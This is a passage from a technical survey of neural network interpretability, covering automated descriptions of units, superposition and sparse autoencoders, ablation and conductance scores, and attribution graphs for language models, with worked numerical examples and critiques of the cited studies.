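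Liu and colleagues applied this to 200 frequently active units in each of four layers of three language models. They found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 descriptions per unit, depending on the layer. Refinement raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

This comparison supports the refinement step but not the paper's broader claim to outperform methods that write a single description, because both versions split the descriptions in the same way. For the single-description method, the paper gives side-by-side examples but no scores. Such scores would also be hard to compare, because each NeuronScope description only has to predict activations for its own share of the excerpts.

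When a unit has several descriptions, the concepts they name may be related. One unit's three descriptions were the word "Rolla" (a university town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and any town in the world. Each description includes the one before it, so the unit may have a single meaning that the system described at three levels of generality.

### Revising labels for vision units

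For image networks, a language model can test its guesses about a unit on generated pictures. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model uses their scores to propose a new label. An image generator then makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader label that summarises the best three, and the method keeps the label with the highest score.

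For one unit, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search found "weightlifting", which scored higher. On average, the language model wrote the winning label for 25% of units, and the winning labels for the rest came from the original list.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) on 100 units from each of six networks. INVERT searches for the concept, or combination of concepts, that best separates high from low activations. DnD uses a model to caption crops of the pictures that activate the unit most, then summarises the captions. The AUC in the table is the chance that a picture generated from the label activates the unit more than a control picture does. The correlation is between the unit's activations on existing pictures and SigLIP's scores for how well the label fits them.

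| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE has an advantage in the AUC test because the test used the same image generator that LINE uses to search for labels whose pictures activate the unit. With a different generator, LINE's AUC fell but stayed above the other methods'. AUC had also failed NeuronEval's label tests.

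The correlations do not depend on the shared generator, but they are very small for every method. A correlation of 0.05 accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in a unit's activation. SigLIP's errors may explain some of this, but the labels leave out most of what the units do. DnD had higher correlations than LINE on both networks trained to recognise scenes, and a software bug affected its results on the two vision transformers.

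In a more direct check, the researchers used an image editor to remove only the labelled object from a photograph. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation to almost zero. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or damaged the rest of the picture, so a failed test did not always mean the label was wrong.

### Describing what a unit does to the output

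The descriptions so far cover the inputs that activate a unit, but a description can also cover the outputs that the unit promotes. For example, a unit that activates on "Barack" might make "Obama" more likely as the next word. The description "responds to the name Barack" would then be correct, but someone reading it would not know what to expect from amplifying the unit.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two methods for writing output-based descriptions and compares them with the usual method, which is based on top examples. It tests each description on both inputs and outputs. Combining all three methods did best on both tests, which suggests that input-based and output-based descriptions contain different information. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract than the input-based ones.

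### Models that describe their own internals

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe features without seeing any top examples. They inserted a feature's vector into the model as if it were a token, asked what activates the feature, and trained the model to reproduce the feature's existing description. They then tested the model on new features and on whole activation vectors, which it had not seen in training.

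All the features and vectors came from Llama-3.1-8B, and several models learned to explain them. Scores are out of 100. The first column gives a language model's rating of how closely a description matches the existing one, and the other two give simulation scores.

| Explaining model | Match with existing description | Simulation, features | Simulation, whole activation vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
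| Llama-3.1-8B (explaining itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, vectors translated beforehand | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation learned during training | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Existing descriptions | 100 | 43.3 | none available |

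Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own internals, because it explains itself better than a larger or different model explains it. They report the same pattern when models predict the effect of changing an activation or removing part of the input. The trained model matched the copying method with only 0.8% of the training data.

Part of the advantage in the table may have a less striking explanation, which is that the explainer and the model it explains represent information in similar coordinates. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the same model, did just as well as the model itself. The 70B model cannot take in the smaller model's vectors directly because its own have a different length. After Li and colleagues trained a translation between the two, the 70B model's scores rose sharply, and its simulation scores on features caught up with those of self-explanation.

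The models also learn from descriptions that another automated procedure wrote, so a model may match them closely partly by repeating their mistakes. Simulation scores are a better check. On features, the model's own descriptions scored slightly higher than those it had learned from. Li and colleagues' simulator was itself a trained model, so Chen's comparison with shuffled descriptions would be useful here too.

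All of these systems describe single units or features. Feldhus and Kopf note that automatically describing whole circuits, in which many components work together, is still an open problem.

### A test on neurons in the macaque brain

If a description captures what activates a unit, new inputs created from the words alone should activate it strongly. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* for neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain. V1 is an early area whose neurons respond to features such as edges at a particular angle. V4 is a later area that responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

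A monkey could not be shown a million pictures, so the study used a "digital twin", a neural network trained on recordings to predict each neuron's response to any picture. The twin ranked 1.2 million ImageNet photographs by each neuron's predicted response. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, wrote detailed captions of the top 15 and bottom 15, then used the captions to summarise what excites or suppresses the neuron. An image generator made new pictures from these descriptions, and a program moved, rotated and resized each one to find the strongest or weakest predicted response.

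The table shows the percentage of neurons whose best picture reached each part of the range of responses to natural photographs. The random photographs were moved, rotated and resized in the same way.

| Area and target | Pictures from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
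| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

A short text therefore contains enough information to produce a strong predicted response in most of these neurons. The method also recovered the known preference of V1 neurons for edges, although the instructions to Gemini did not mention it. Suppression in V1 was harder to describe, perhaps because exact angles and fine patterns are hard to specify in words.

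Counting only the best picture makes success easier. Among ten random photographs, the chance that at least one exceeds the 95th percentile is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But the chance that at least one exceeds the 99th percentile is only about 10%, so luck with several attempts cannot explain the 84.4% for V4.

The bigger limitation is that a description can pass this test even if it is too narrow, as in other tests on generated pictures. A description that is too broad can also pass this one, because a single picture that happens to activate the neuron is enough.

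No monkey saw the new pictures either. The twin predicted the responses, so strictly speaking the experiment tests descriptions of units in an artificial network that imitates the neurons. Similar twins have made successful predictions in experiments on living animals. Lad and colleagues included only neurons that the twin predicted reasonably well, 52% of those recorded in V4 and 84% in V1, so the 96.1% does not apply to V4 neurons in general.

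The photographs for the search came from ImageNet, which was also used to build the V4 twin. Lad and colleagues note that the language model and image generator were probably trained on similar pictures, so the descriptions might work less well on drawings or scientific images. But the random photographs do much worse when passed through the same twin, so shared training data cannot explain the whole result.

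## Units that respond to several concepts

Some units respond to concepts that have little in common. For example, BERT's unit 221 responds to songs and historical dates, and ResNet-50's unit 136 responds to snow and dog-like animals. If a description lists all of a unit's concepts, the reader still can't tell which one caused a given activation. Many researchers have therefore turned from single units to directions, which combine several units.

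### What makes a unit polysemantic

Polysemantic units are usually defined only by the inputs that activate them, as in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Barez and colleagues also require that changing a unit's activation influence the model's behaviour in ways related to each concept. The evidence about units 136 and 221 shows only what activates them.

Whether two concepts are unrelated depends partly on vocabulary. The GoogLeNet unit that seems to respond to both jets and white ellipsoids may detect only one thing, since the body of a jet is often a smooth white shape. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. On this view, a unit is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary.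 They cite Cammarata's argument that seemingly polysemantic units often detect a single coherent pattern.

### Three concepts in two units

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer stores more concepts than it has units. It could do this by giving each concept a direction, meaning a fixed combination of activations, instead of a unit of its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in small ReLU networks with artificial data. Two units are enough to hold three concepts:

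d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the strengths of the concepts in an input, the activations of the two units are

h = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃

The next layer reads each concept back by multiplying h by that concept's direction and applying ReLU:

ŝ_i = max(0, d_i · h)

The two units have no ReLU of their own, so their activations can be negative.

| Concepts present | Unit one | Unit two | Concept one, read back | Concept two, read back | Concept three, read back |
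|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One and two | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only concept one is present, the three products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the negative values, so the output is correct for all three concepts. When concepts one and two occur together, they interfere, and each is recovered at half strength. When all three occur together, they cancel out.

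Every concept changes unit one's activation, and an activation of −0.5 could come from concept two or concept three. Its top examples would all show concept one, though, so the unit would seem to detect only that concept.

Interference causes little error if concepts rarely occur together. Suppose each concept is present with probability p, always at strength 1 and independently of the others. With superposition, the expected squared error summed over the three readings is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The layer could instead reserve one unit each for concepts one and two and always output p for concept three, for an error of p(1 − p). The errors are equal at p = 1/3. At p = 0.01, superposition has about 65 times less error (0.00015 against 0.0099), but at p = 0.5 it has more than twice as much (0.56 against 0.25). Elhage and colleagues also found that superposition helps when concepts are sparse, meaning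 that each is present in few inputs.

In a layer with 1,000 units, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.03 in size, compared with 0.5 in the example. A large layer could therefore represent many more concepts than it has units, with little interference between any two concepts.

If superposition causes polysemantic units, they should be most common where concepts are rarest. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that the share of such units increases with depth in Inception V1, whose later layers detect more specific and therefore rarer things. Transformer language models alternate attention layers with layers of ordinary units, called MLP layers, and units in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites experiments that also found many superposed concepts in early layers,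 but dedicated units for high-level concepts in the middle layers.

These observations fit the hypothesis, but polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. Two concepts with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) do not interfere, because they are at right angles, yet both units respond to both concepts. The survey also cites a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even when a network has more units than concepts. Barez and colleagues therefore still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

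### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts' directions from a layer's activations. It is a second network with two parts. The encoder turns the activations h into a longer list of feature activations z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = max(0, W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

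The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the approximation is from the real activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature activations to zero, and λ sets its strength. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and researchers usually fix its length at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving the feature activations and doubling the columns' lengths, without reducing the number of active features.

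An ideal sparse autoencoder for the two-unit layer has three features and uses d₁, d₂ and d₃ as both its encoder weights and its decoder columns. When concept two is present, h = (−0.5, 0.87) gives z = (0, 1, 0). The reconstruction is exact and the loss is λ. Feature two is active only for concept two, whereas each unit also responds to another concept. One can therefore describe features instead of units, using the same methods of top examples, concept labels and simulation scores.

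The penalty also shrinks activations that should be large, so training does not find exactly this solution. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when feature two has an activation of 0.9 instead of 1. Top-k autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest feature activations for each input. Other versions learn a separate threshold for each feature.

Concepts that occur together cause a bigger problem. Concepts one and two together give h = (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. Reconstructing it exactly from features one and two requires each to have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A fourth feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87) could reconstruct it alone with an activation of 1, for a penalty of only λ. If the two concepts often occur together, the penalty favours a feature for the combination, even if the rest of the network treats them separately.

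### Comparing units with other directions

The comparisons in AlexNet and BERT used random mixtures of units, so they provide little evidence about directions that a method has selected to be informative.

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) argued that a single unit's preferred input is insufficient and sometimes misleading, because some units respond to very different inputs and units usually act together. They recorded Inception V1's activations on a million photographs, then used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components in data, to find 16 directions in each of the first two layers. To see what a direction represented, they generated pictures that reproduced the activations at points along it. Along one direction, the pictures showed finer and finer vertical edges.

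The researchers judged that the directions in each layer covered all seven properties they expected, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between orange and blue. Principal component analysis, which only allows directions at right angles to each other, missed two of the seven in the first layer and one in the second.

A few directions can summarise much of what an early layer responds to. The experiment did not test whether people understand directions better than units, and the expected properties came from an earlier study of individual units. The researchers judged the pictures themselves and acknowledged the risk of confirmation bias.

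The evidence for sparse autoencoders is more direct. According to Barez and colleagues, many sparse autoencoder features are substantially more monosemantic than units, and changing some of these features influences the model's behaviour. But some concepts may not be single directions. Barez and colleagues list studies of representations that a linear description does not capture well, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* questioned in 2022 whether one direction can represent a concept throughout a nonlinear network.

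Several units or features can also be described together. If one is active for tigers and cars and another for tigers and birds, both are active only for tigers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues worked out when such combinations can isolate a concept. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that activate every feature in a group form a region without dents or holes. Two features can isolate temperatures between 10 and 20 degrees, but no group can isolate temperatures that are either below 10 or above 20, because any such region that contains 5 and 25 also contains 15.

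### Problems with learned features

A feature can be narrower than its description. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with "s" that stays inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" covers that word instead. They call this absorption. With a larger dictionary, a feature may also split into several narrower ones. This helps if a feature for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but the new features may just detect particular words.

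A feature can also be broader than its description. Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out that someone looking for a feature that covers tigers may find one and miss that it also covers cars, which they might discover if they started from the feature instead. Even a description that fits every input in the probe dataset can fail on new inputs, because the feature may also be active in regions where the dataset had no examples.

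The features also depend on chance. According to Barez and colleagues, two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may almost never be active.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, asked whether the most active features are also the easiest to interpret. They measured a feature's dominance, its share of the total feature activation on an input:

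ρ_i(x) = z_i(x) / Σ_j z_j(x)

If the active features have activations of 6, 3 and 1, the first has a dominance of 0.6. The researchers tested more than 600 sparse autoencoders and over 28,000 of their features. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a language model then used the description to rank three excerpts by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would give the correct order 17% of the time.

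The order was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small on average but varied with the type of autoencoder, from 5.9 percentage points in favor of the rest to a slight advantage for the dominant features. It was statistically significant for five of the seven types.

A low score could also mean that the language model wrote a poor description of a feature with a single meaning. But the gap persisted with longer descriptions and other language models. In a test on 210 autoencoders with known artificial concepts, which needed no language model, the dominant features were also less likely to respond to only one concept. Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but they measure only how active a feature is, not how much it affects the output.

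The dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Such pairs may divide one concept between different contexts. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the test data, but only seven times together. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations where neither was active raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount. Someone who described the features only by their inputs would think they were unrelated.

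Even with perfect directions, a whole network would be hard to explain because some weights exist only where the directions of different concepts overlap. In the earlier example, the reading for concept two has a weight of −0.5 on concept one for this reason, although the two concepts may be unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central obstacle to moving from attribution graphs, which explain the model's behaviour on one example, to explaining the model in general.

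### The case for keeping units

Units are part of the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's activations. The part it fails to reconstruct is left in an error term that no feature describes. Studying units also requires no second network, which matters for following a model throughout its training.

The common objection is that a behaviour involves too many units to be understandable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that is enough to make the model choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked units by attribution, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the activations of all others with their averages. The measure of success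 was

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb forms. The subscripts stand for the circuit alone, the model with every candidate unit replaced, and the full model. If m is 3.6, 0 and 4 in these three cases, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also replaced only the circuit, which should bring m close to m_none.

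Circuit size depended heavily on which part of the MLP layer was measured. An MLP layer first computes its units' activations and then mixes them with another set of weights to produce its output. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the coordinates of that output. Using the activations before the mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller, possibly because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which gives individual units a special role.

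With integrated gradients as the attribution method, circuits built from units still had to be somewhat larger than those built from features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with RelP, a form of relevance propagation that holds attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, and splits relevance equally between the factors of a product, as AttnLRP does. With RelP, about 200 units gave almost perfect results.

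The paper's claim that units are as sparse as learned features therefore depends on the attribution method. The evidence also comes mainly from four simple sentence patterns, with 40 test pairs each. In the count of 200, the same unit at two token positions counts as two. The comparison is also slightly mismatched, because the autoencoders worked on the layers' outputs rather than on the activations before the mixing.

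Even the units in a small circuit can respond to several concepts. In the example with three concepts, the activations for concept one are (1, 0), so a circuit containing only unit one is enough to represent it. But unit one also responds to the other two concepts.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues examined what the units represent. They asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 units with high attributions, selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any of the other groups except "state" also changed the answer in the expected way. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital"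 unit made the model name the state instead of its capital.

These experiments show that some units have a clear and useful role. We learn less from them about the other 234 units, and Arora and colleagues concede that such circuits still contain too many units for a person to interpret easily. They make the modest and reasonable recommendation that anyone who proposes a new kind of learned feature should compare it with the units.

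Researchers can also train a network to have units that are easier to describe. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* forces most weights to be zero, which leaves each unit with only a few connections. The resulting circuits often contain units that match natural concepts, but sparser weights make the model less capable. An earlier attempt changed the function that units apply to their summed inputs. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), this produced more units with a single meaning but made others harder to interpret.

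## Measuring what a unit contributes to a decision

A unit's effect on the output depends on the weights that follow it, and a description of the inputs that activate the unit doesn't include those weights. Suppose the two-unit network, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and f = 2h₁ + h₂, had a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero. That unit could detect airplanes perfectly, but the output would never depend on it. If its outgoing weight were negative, detecting an airplane would lower the score for the class.

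At x = (2, 1), the activations of h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 3. Multiplying them by their outgoing weights gives contributions of 2 and 3 to the output of 5. So h₂ is three times as active as h₁ but contributes only 1.5 times as much.

### Ablation and conductance

Ablation measures a unit's contribution by replacing its activation and rerunning the rest of the network. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 3, and setting h₂ to zero lowers it to 2. These drops of 2 and 3 sum to the original output because the output is a weighted sum of the units. The drops may not sum to the output when more layers follow. For example, if a later unit takes the maximum of two equal activations, removing either one alone changes nothing, just as occlusion misses duplicated inputs.

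The result also depends on the replacement value. If h₂ averages 2 over the data, replacing it with that average lowers the output by only 1. This drop measures how much the unit's deviation from its average activation contributes to the output.

Conductance avoids removing anything. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, derived it from integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input. By the chain rule, the effect of an input dimension on the output is a sum of effects through each unit of a hidden layer. The conductance of unit j for input dimension i keeps only the part that goes through that unit:

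C_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h_j)(∂h_j/∂x_i) dα

Both derivatives are taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Summing over the input dimensions gives the unit's total conductance, while summing instead over the units of a layer gives integrated gradients. A layer's total conductance is therefore f(x) − f(x′).

With a baseline of zero, both units are active along the whole line. The conductance of h₁ is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for x₁ and 1 × 2 × (−1) = −2 for x₂, a total of 2. The conductance of h₂ totals 3. With the baseline (0, 2), h₁ still has a conductance of 2, but h₂ has only 1, because its value was already 2 at the baseline. So which unit seems more important depends on the baseline.

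A simpler score multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that this can overstate the unit's contribution. For example, if the activation h is 1.1 and the next layer computes max(0, h − 1), the output is 0.1, but gradient times activation is 1.1. Conductance from a baseline of zero gives 0.1. Another score, internal influence, averages the gradient along the line but ignores how much the activation changes, so it can have the wrong sign.

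The researchers compared the four scores on an Inception network trained on ImageNet. For 100 pictures, they removed the ten units that each method scored highest, one at a time. They also trained small classifiers to distinguish five classes using only the five units that each method ranked highest. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Score | Correlation with the effect of ablation | Accuracy with five units |
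|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% |

Even among a picture's most active units, activation barely predicted the effect of removing one. Gradient times activation predicted it best. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider that result an artefact, because removing one unit at a time resembles taking a gradient. But for someone who wants to know the effect of removing one unit, the result is a good reason to use gradient times activation, which is also the simpler score.

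Conductance identified small groups of units that matter together. Removing an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 units, starting with the highest conductance, was enough to change the predicted class, and only three pictures needed more than ten removals. When the researchers chose units by internal influence instead, removing the top ten changed the prediction for only five of the 100 pictures. In a network that classified reviews as positive or negative, by contrast, many units contributed to each decision.

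### Restricting the backward pass to one unit

Relevance propagation passes through the hidden units before it reaches the input. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses this to produce a separate heatmap for each unit. The method, CRP, propagates the class score back to a hidden layer, sets the relevance of every unit except the chosen one to zero, and continues to the pixels. In the two-unit network, this splits the basic rule's attribution of (6, −1) into (4, −2) through h₁ and (2, 1) through h₂.

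In the ordinary attribution, x₂ looks like weak evidence against the class. The separate scores show that it counts against the class through h₁ and for it through h₂. If we also know that h₁ responds to the difference between the inputs and h₂ to their sum, we can explain both what the units represent and how they led to this decision.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head but did not show whether the colour or the shape of the eye and the red stripe mattered, or how important they were compared with the feathers. CRP located a "red spot" unit and a "black eyes" unit at the head and two "dots" units on the torso. The dotted texture contributed most to the classification. The "red spot" unit also picked up a red stripe in the tail feathers.

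One can repeat the procedure starting from a hidden unit to find which units in earlier layers contributed to it. For example, a VGG-16 unit that Achtibat and colleagues called "animal on branch" contributed to the class "bee eater". On one photograph, this unit's relevance came mainly from earlier units for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

Achtibat and colleagues find out what a unit represents by looking for the pictures in which it has the highest relevance for a class, instead of the highest activation. The same unit can then have different example pictures for different classes. In the two-unit network, both criteria select the same inputs for h₁, because its relevance is always twice its activation. In a deeper network, the effect of an activation on the output varies from picture to picture, so a picture may activate a unit strongly even though the unit hardly affects the output.

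CRP's results depend on the choice of propagation rule. With the positive-only rule, the relevance through h₁ is (2, 0), which leaves out the evidence against the class. Researchers also name the units from their own reading of the example pictures. CRP therefore combines relevance scores with unit names without making either more reliable.

### Do selective units matter more?

The methods so far concern one decision. Researchers also use ablation to find out which units a network depends on over a whole dataset. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether these are the units that respond mainly to a single class. They defined

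selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. If these are 3 and 1, the selectivity is 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the test loss rose. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In networks for the CIFAR-10 photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed none. In an ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or searching for the inputs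 that activate a unit most, may be misleading.

The same study found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can only memorise, lost accuracy faster as more units were removed. In the CIFAR-10 networks, replacing activations with their averages reduced accuracy more than setting them to zero, even though averaging removes only the part of the activation that varies.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one of 365 classes lowers the average by 0.06 points, so damage to a single class will almost never be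 noticeable in overall accuracy.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 losses is partly due to chance, but a 23-point loss is 46 of the class's 200 test pictures, too many for chance alone. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective unit tends to cause a larger loss in the worst-affected class, although they confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to the loss in overall accuracy. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a much weaker relation, with a correlation of magnitude about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

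To avoid counting units that seemed important only by chance, Bau and colleagues ranked units on the training pictures, then used other pictures to measure how much accuracy fell when they removed the top units. For the class "ski resort", the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these four, the classifier's accuracy at telling ski resorts apart from all other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results of removing larger groups.

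| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resort | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The left-hand accuracies give equal weight to ski resorts and other scenes. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, these accuracies imply that it recognised about 63% of ski resorts before the 20 units were removed and 7% afterwards. Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0%.

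The two results are compatible. Morcos and colleagues averaged the damage over all classes, while Bau and colleagues measured it for the class in question. The two groups also studied different properties, class selectivity in the first case and how well a unit matches a concept in the second. A snow unit can help with ski slopes, igloos and mountains, so it may have low class selectivity and still match a concept well. Bau and colleagues found that the units that matched concepts best were important to many classes. Morcos and colleagues had said that their results might not extend to selectivity for features.

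*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that removing single units can mislead when other units carry the same information. Ablation also shows only what a particular trained network depends on. The bed unit is important to the network that has it, but another network might do the task without such units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. They concluded that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that reducing it made them more robust to naturally occurring corruptions of the input.

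### Attribution graphs for language models

In a language model, a contribution passes through many layers, so a list of scores for one layer leaves out most of the route. An attribution graph shows the route for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active units or features, and the possible next tokens. The edge from node s to node t measures the direct effect of one on the other:

A_st = a_s w_st

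Here a_s is the activation of s, and w_st is the total weight of the direct connections between s and t. In the two-unit network, the edges into h₁ are 2 × 1 = 2 from x₁ and 1 × (−1) = −1 from x₂, which sum to h₁'s activation of 1. The edge from h₁ to the output is 1 × 2 = 2. The contribution of x₁ to the output through h₁ is its edge into h₁ times the weight from h₁ to the output, or 2 × 2 = 4, which matches the CRP result.

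Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built such graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They used the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, as nodes. The transcoder predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers, and each feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones. They held the attention patterns and the normalisation constant at their values for the prompt to make the direct effects linear. They then discarded the weakest nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour that the full graph accounts for.

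One prompt introduced the "National Digital Analytics Group" and ended with an open bracket and the letter N, and the model continued it with "DAG". The graph's three main paths began at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", went through features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and met at features that promote "DAG". "National" had little influence, perhaps because it mainly affects where the model attends. The graph includes information that attention moves between tokens, but does not show why attention moved it.

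The graph describes a substitute for the model. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes for each prompt they study, which make up the difference between the substitute and the original. The outputs then match exactly, but because the corrections force the match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. To test whether they do, the researchers changed features in the original model. The effects generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

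Newer transcoders have reduced the errors only a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a similar design. The score is the share of the traced influence that reaches the output through features rather than error nodes, so more than a third is still unexplained. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for other models, says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

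### Describing groups of units automatically

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers usually sort the nodes into groups and name them by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce this labour, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the whole process. ADAG uses ordinary units as nodes and gives each unit two profiles for every prompt:

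input profile: x_i ∂h/∂x_i for each input token i

output profile: h ∂f_k/∂h for each likely next token k

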